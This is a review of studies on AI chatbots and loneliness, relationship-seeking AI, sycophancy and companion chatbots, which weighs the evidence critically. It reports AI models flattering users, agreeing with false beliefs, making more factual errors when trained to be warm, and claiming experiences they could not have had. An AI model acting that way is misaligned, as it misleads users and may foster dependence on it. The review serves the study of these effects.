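A longer study can at least show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. The participants came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia and answered four surveys (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). At each survey, between 26% and 30% of them were using chatbots socially (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study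 finds*).

Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted more loneliness at the next survey. When they used a broader questionnaire about social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

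There is some evidence for a vicious circle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become lonelier, but it comes from combining results from two different measures. One is a single question, which is more easily swayed by a bad week. The other is a broader questionnaire, which is more stable and therefore more reliable, but may be slow to register a real change within four months. The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots seems somewhat stronger than the evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier.

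 Folk and Dunn themselves urge caution, because their analyses were exploratory.

Companion chatbots are better suited to studying such effects because their users come for company. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

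None of these directly predicted wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for wellbeing at the start and chatbot use at follow-up. They did find an indirect association. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and people who used them intensively at that point had slightly lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two associations gives an indirect association of −0.03 standard deviations for intensity, and −0.02 each for companionship and confiding.

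Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots lower wellbeing by displacing human contact. Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with other people in person (−0.14 to −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The explanation is plausible, but this part of the analysis measures chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing all at the second survey. Someone who became depressed might see fewer friends and talk to chatbots more, which would produce the same pattern. The study also lost 63% of its original participants, and those who remained may differ from those who left.

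### Giving up AI for two weeks

Zhao and colleagues avoided reverse causation by randomly assigning people to stop using AI. In mid-2026 they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

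The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day break. For a person of average loneliness, that is a move from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The effect is small and the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly −0.19 to −0.01). Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. The break had no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing, which is consistent with earlier studies, including a four-week trial that varied how relationship-seeking an AI was.

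This is weak evidence that a friendly chatbot makes people lonely, because few of the participants were giving up a companion. Among them, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

Participants who took the longer break had more in-person interactions and felt more socially supported, and they did not work significantly less. Some described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they would normally have asked AI. But only 7.7% of responses explicitly mentioned turning to people instead, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. In an exploratory analysis, people who socialised more, or enjoyed it more, after one week tended to be less lonely at the end.

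The result points to displaced human contact, because an assistant that supplies a good recipe makes a call to one's mother equally unnecessary whether it is curt or warm. A friendly manner might make people turn to AI more readily, but the experiment could not test that because participants gave up all AI assistants, whatever their tone.

The result also counts somewhat against the idea that each extra minute of use does harm. People who had used ChatGPT for more minutes a day did not benefit more from the break, but people who had held an account for longer did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more of their day.

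Even this experiment has limitations. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, and those who expected a break from AI to improve their social lives may have made more effort to see people. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, although the estimates were similar when the researchers corrected for this. The experiment also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who regarded ChatGPT as a close friend would probably have refused, so the effect of a break on the most attached users remains unknown.

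## Experiments that vary how warm or agreeable the AI is

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave about 2,000 British adults an AI for four weeks and randomly assigned how it behaved. The researchers were mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. By contrast, the deactivation experiment took AI away from people, regardless of how it behaved.

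### A dial for relationship-seeking

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations while the model is running. If h stands for the activations at one layer and v for the steering vector, the model carries on from

h + λv

where λ works like a dial. At 0 the model behaves as usual, a positive value pushes it towards some trait, and a negative value pushes it away. To find v, Kirk and colleagues generated about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

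They applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five settings from −1 to +1. Towards +1, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences it could not have had and showed investment in the user. At −1, it was cold and formal. The vector therefore changes warmth and relationship-seeking together.

The researchers steered the model instead of telling it to be friendly because users can persuade a model to drop an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, instructed models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points.

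In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person a setting of the dial, a type of topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy debates) and an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. Memory made little difference. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparisons between the two are weaker evidence.

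The table shows how much higher people scored, on average, with the two relationship-seeking settings than with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points out of 100 |
| Finding the AI engaging | +7.4 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
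| Liking the AI | +5.4 points |
| Positive mood just after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

### Liking and wanting

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking AI, whose rating fell by 0.17 points per session, and the other half came from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding one, whose rating rose by 0.19. A friendly manner thus seems to give an AI an early advantage that partly fades. Arena's voters mostly judge a single exchange, so they see the AI when this advantage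 is greatest.

People liked the +0.5 setting best and found the full-strength version somewhat off-putting. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28, a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama to the version people liked most.

As a measure of attachment, participants rated every Friday how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Sadness rose over the month, and rose faster with relationship-seeking AI, even as that AI became less engaging. Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (being driven to seek more). The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep returning to a game that is no longer fun. The researchers argue that relationship-seeking AI can cause a milder separation of liking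 from wanting. In healthy human relationships, the early excitement also fades, but people come to feel better understood. In the trial, participants felt less understood over time, and this decline was faster with relationship-seeking AI.

The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good, so it may reflect the coming loss more than a steadily growing attachment. A behavioural test also gave a less clear result. At the end, the researchers told participants that they would shut down the servers and offered them the chance to say goodbye, which would take some extra time, and 44% accepted. Goodbyes were most common at the moderate setting but also fairly common at the coldest, so relationship-seeking AI did not significantly increase them overall.

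Being sad on a Friday also falls far short of emotional dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, describes studies of people who spend more and more time with an AI, see it as essential to daily life and feel incomplete without it. Kirk and colleagues could not observe most of this, because they decided how much participants used the AI and paid them to use it.

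### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide a minority who react badly. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated how each participant's liking for the AI and sadness at the end of each week changed over time. They treat liking the AI less and less while feeling increasingly sad as a sign of dependency, and 23% of participants showed this pattern. It was more common with relationship-seeking AI, with one additional person showing it for every 23 who used that AI instead of the relationship-avoiding one.

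One in 23 is about 4 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, it implies a rise from roughly 21% of users to 25%. The difference was larger, at one extra person in 11 (about 9 percentage points), between people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking AI and people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

The evidence for the first figure is weak. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and got a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The individual trends are also noisy, since each person's sadness trend is based on at most four answers to one question. The main classification counts only a trend's direction, so it groups people whose liking for the AI fell slightly with people who came to hate it.

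Another problem is that people gave the relationship-seeking AI higher ratings at the start, so those ratings had further to fall. Suppose one person's rating of it drops from 75 to 70, while another person's rating of a cold AI rises from 60 to 65. Only the first person can count as showing signs of dependency, although they still like their AI more. Because sadness tended to rise in every group, the difference in starting ratings could produce some or all of the extra cases.

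It is also unclear how far the figure applies to current products. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024 and is much weaker than today's leading models, which may be better at holding people's interest or at helping them. The comparison is also with an unusually cold AI, which few companies would sell.

### Does using a warm AI create the demand for it?

People who used relationship-seeking AI for four weeks were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no significant effect a month later. Kirk and colleagues suggest that using relationship-seeking AI could make people want more of it, which would encourage companies to supply it and further increase demand.

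If they are right, popularity is weaker evidence that a warm persona suits people, because their taste for it comes partly from using it. The same would apply to the loyalty of GPT-4o's users, who became attached to it through use. But people also learn what they like by trying things. Someone who takes up choir singing and then wants more of it has not been manipulated, and some participants may have discovered a new use for AI. A taste acquired through use is more worrying if satisfying it does people no good.

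People may also not act on these intentions. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned people who had not sought out a companion chatbot to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Four weeks later, 22% of the Replika group said they had continued after the study, compared with 62% of the word-game group.

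The topic of conversation mattered at least as much as the AI's manner. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, discussing emotional topics instead of politics raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points and reliance, such as wanting to take problems to the AI between sessions, by 8.6 points. Relationship-seeking behavior by the AI raised reliance by only 2.7 points. Making chatbots colder might therefore do little to reduce reliance among people who confide in them every day.

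### No lasting effect on wellbeing

Relationship-seeking AI left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, though the benefit shrank over four weeks. To see whether the AI improved wellbeing, Kirk and colleagues gave people standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the four weeks. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

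Neither score differed significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. An average effect at the edge of that range would move a typical person only from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. This result is much more informative than the engaging-voice result in the MIT trial, and is good evidence that four weeks of a friendlier manner neither helps nor harms most people's emotional health, although a serious effect on a few people might not show up in the average.

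Surprisingly, emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. People who had emotional conversations ended the month about as well as those in the separate study who had talked to the AI only once, so the conversations were not clearly harmful. People who debated policy ended the month slightly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that confiding in the AI may have taken the place of something more beneficial, but this relies on the comparison between studies, which they did not randomise.

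### Warmth often brings sycophancy with it

Raising the setting also made the model more sycophantic. On a standard test, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, though participants used a narrower range of settings. People may therefore have liked the model, or become attached to it, partly because it agreed with them.

Ordinary training can link the two traits in the same way. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the AI's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then trained five models on the results. The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on factual questions, medical questions and disinformation tests. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and it also widened when the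 user expressed sadness.

The researchers also trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies. These models stayed about as accurate as before or improved, so the extra training itself probably didn't make the warm models less accurate. Instructing a model to be warm instead of training it had a weaker and less consistent effect, but even a tone setting could make a chatbot more sycophantic unless the company checks for it.

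### What agreement does by itself

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tried to separate agreeableness from warmth. They gave three versions of GPT-4o the same instructions on tone and varied only how each treated the user's views. The sycophantic version affirmed them, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one raised counterarguments.

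The experiments may not fully separate sycophancy from warmth. To make the neutral version, the researchers had a model delete any validating or affirming language from its replies, which could also have removed some warmth. Participants in one experiment rated the sycophantic version higher for understanding and care.

In another experiment, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with each version, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a chatbot's personality is unlikely to protect them from sycophancy. That is a reasonable worry about OpenAI's case for customisation, though 45%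 of people chose another version, and nobody had told participants what the styles were or what effects they might have.

To study longer use, the researchers followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. One group used no AI, and each of the other participants had 12 conversations with one of the three versions. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, where uncritical support is most likely to do harm.

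People who used the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who used the sycophantic version would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with other people.

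Ibrahim and colleagues think that the sycophantic AI made human company seem worse by comparison. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. In a shorter experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version made participants expect that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them. Friends who ask awkward questions could seem tiring compared with a chatbot that always takes the user's side.

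The finding still needs replication. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the researchers found no significant effect on three of their four main outcomes: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above average. The sycophantic AI did affect the fourth, making people almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. The satisfaction result also compares the sycophantic AI with a neutral one, so it could mean that the neutral version made people feel slightly better about their social lives.

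In this study, unlike in Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt increasingly understood by the AI as the weeks passed, especially by the sycophantic version. The two teams used different models and topics, so the contrast may mean little. But people might plausibly tire of an AI's jokes and claimed feelings sooner than of hearing that they were right.

### When companion chatbots ease loneliness

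*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a caring manner helps. The researchers randomly assigned 1,381 people to spend 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. One was a caring companion, another was a formal assistant that gave no emotional responses, and the third could help only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the limited chatbot.

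People felt far more heard by the companion than by the assistant, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this explains most of the companion's advantage. The name and interface also differed, so warmth may not explain all of it. In a smaller experiment, 15 minutes of chatting with either an AI companion or another person reduced loneliness by about 7 points, while doing nothing for the same time increased it by 5.

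De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to an AI companion every day for a week. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before each conversation and 30.7 afterwards, and it fell after each day's conversation. But loneliness also declined over the week in a control group that only answered the loneliness questions. The companion group scored roughly 5 points lower than the control group after a chat, so the two groups were about equally lonely before one. The companion seems to have reduced loneliness each day, but the effect had worn off by the next day.

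Longer trials that compare an AI companion with some other activity have found no lasting benefit. Guingrich and Graziano found that, after three weeks, people who used Replika did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health from people who played word games. But only 155 people completed the trial, so it could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of nearly half a standard deviation.

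In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) based their chatbot, Sam, on findings from relationship science about good support. UBC Psychology reports that Sam did no better than a one-sentence daily journal in this trial of students. Students exchanged only about eight to ten messages on average with Sam or with the stranger they were texting, according to Gizmodo, but that much contact with a stranger was enough to help.

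Differences in when researchers measure loneliness and what they compare the chatbot with explain some of the apparent conflict between the results. Li told 404 Media that people feel less lonely if asked right after talking to a chatbot. A questionnaire after two or three weeks is more likely to show whether they also feel less lonely when they aren't talking to it. Students who talked to Sam showed some improvement, which would have looked like a success without the journal group for comparison. A companion that reduces loneliness as much as a human stranger does in 15 minutes may still help less than a person over two weeks, when two students can start to get to know each other.

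None of these trials shows how a companion affects the people who most want one, because researchers assigned the chatbots to volunteers who had mostly not sought them out. In Guingrich and Graziano's study, participants who began with a stronger wish for company tended to see Replika as more humanlike. Those who saw it that way were more likely to believe that it had improved their social lives, but their scores on the social health questionnaire were no better than anyone else's.
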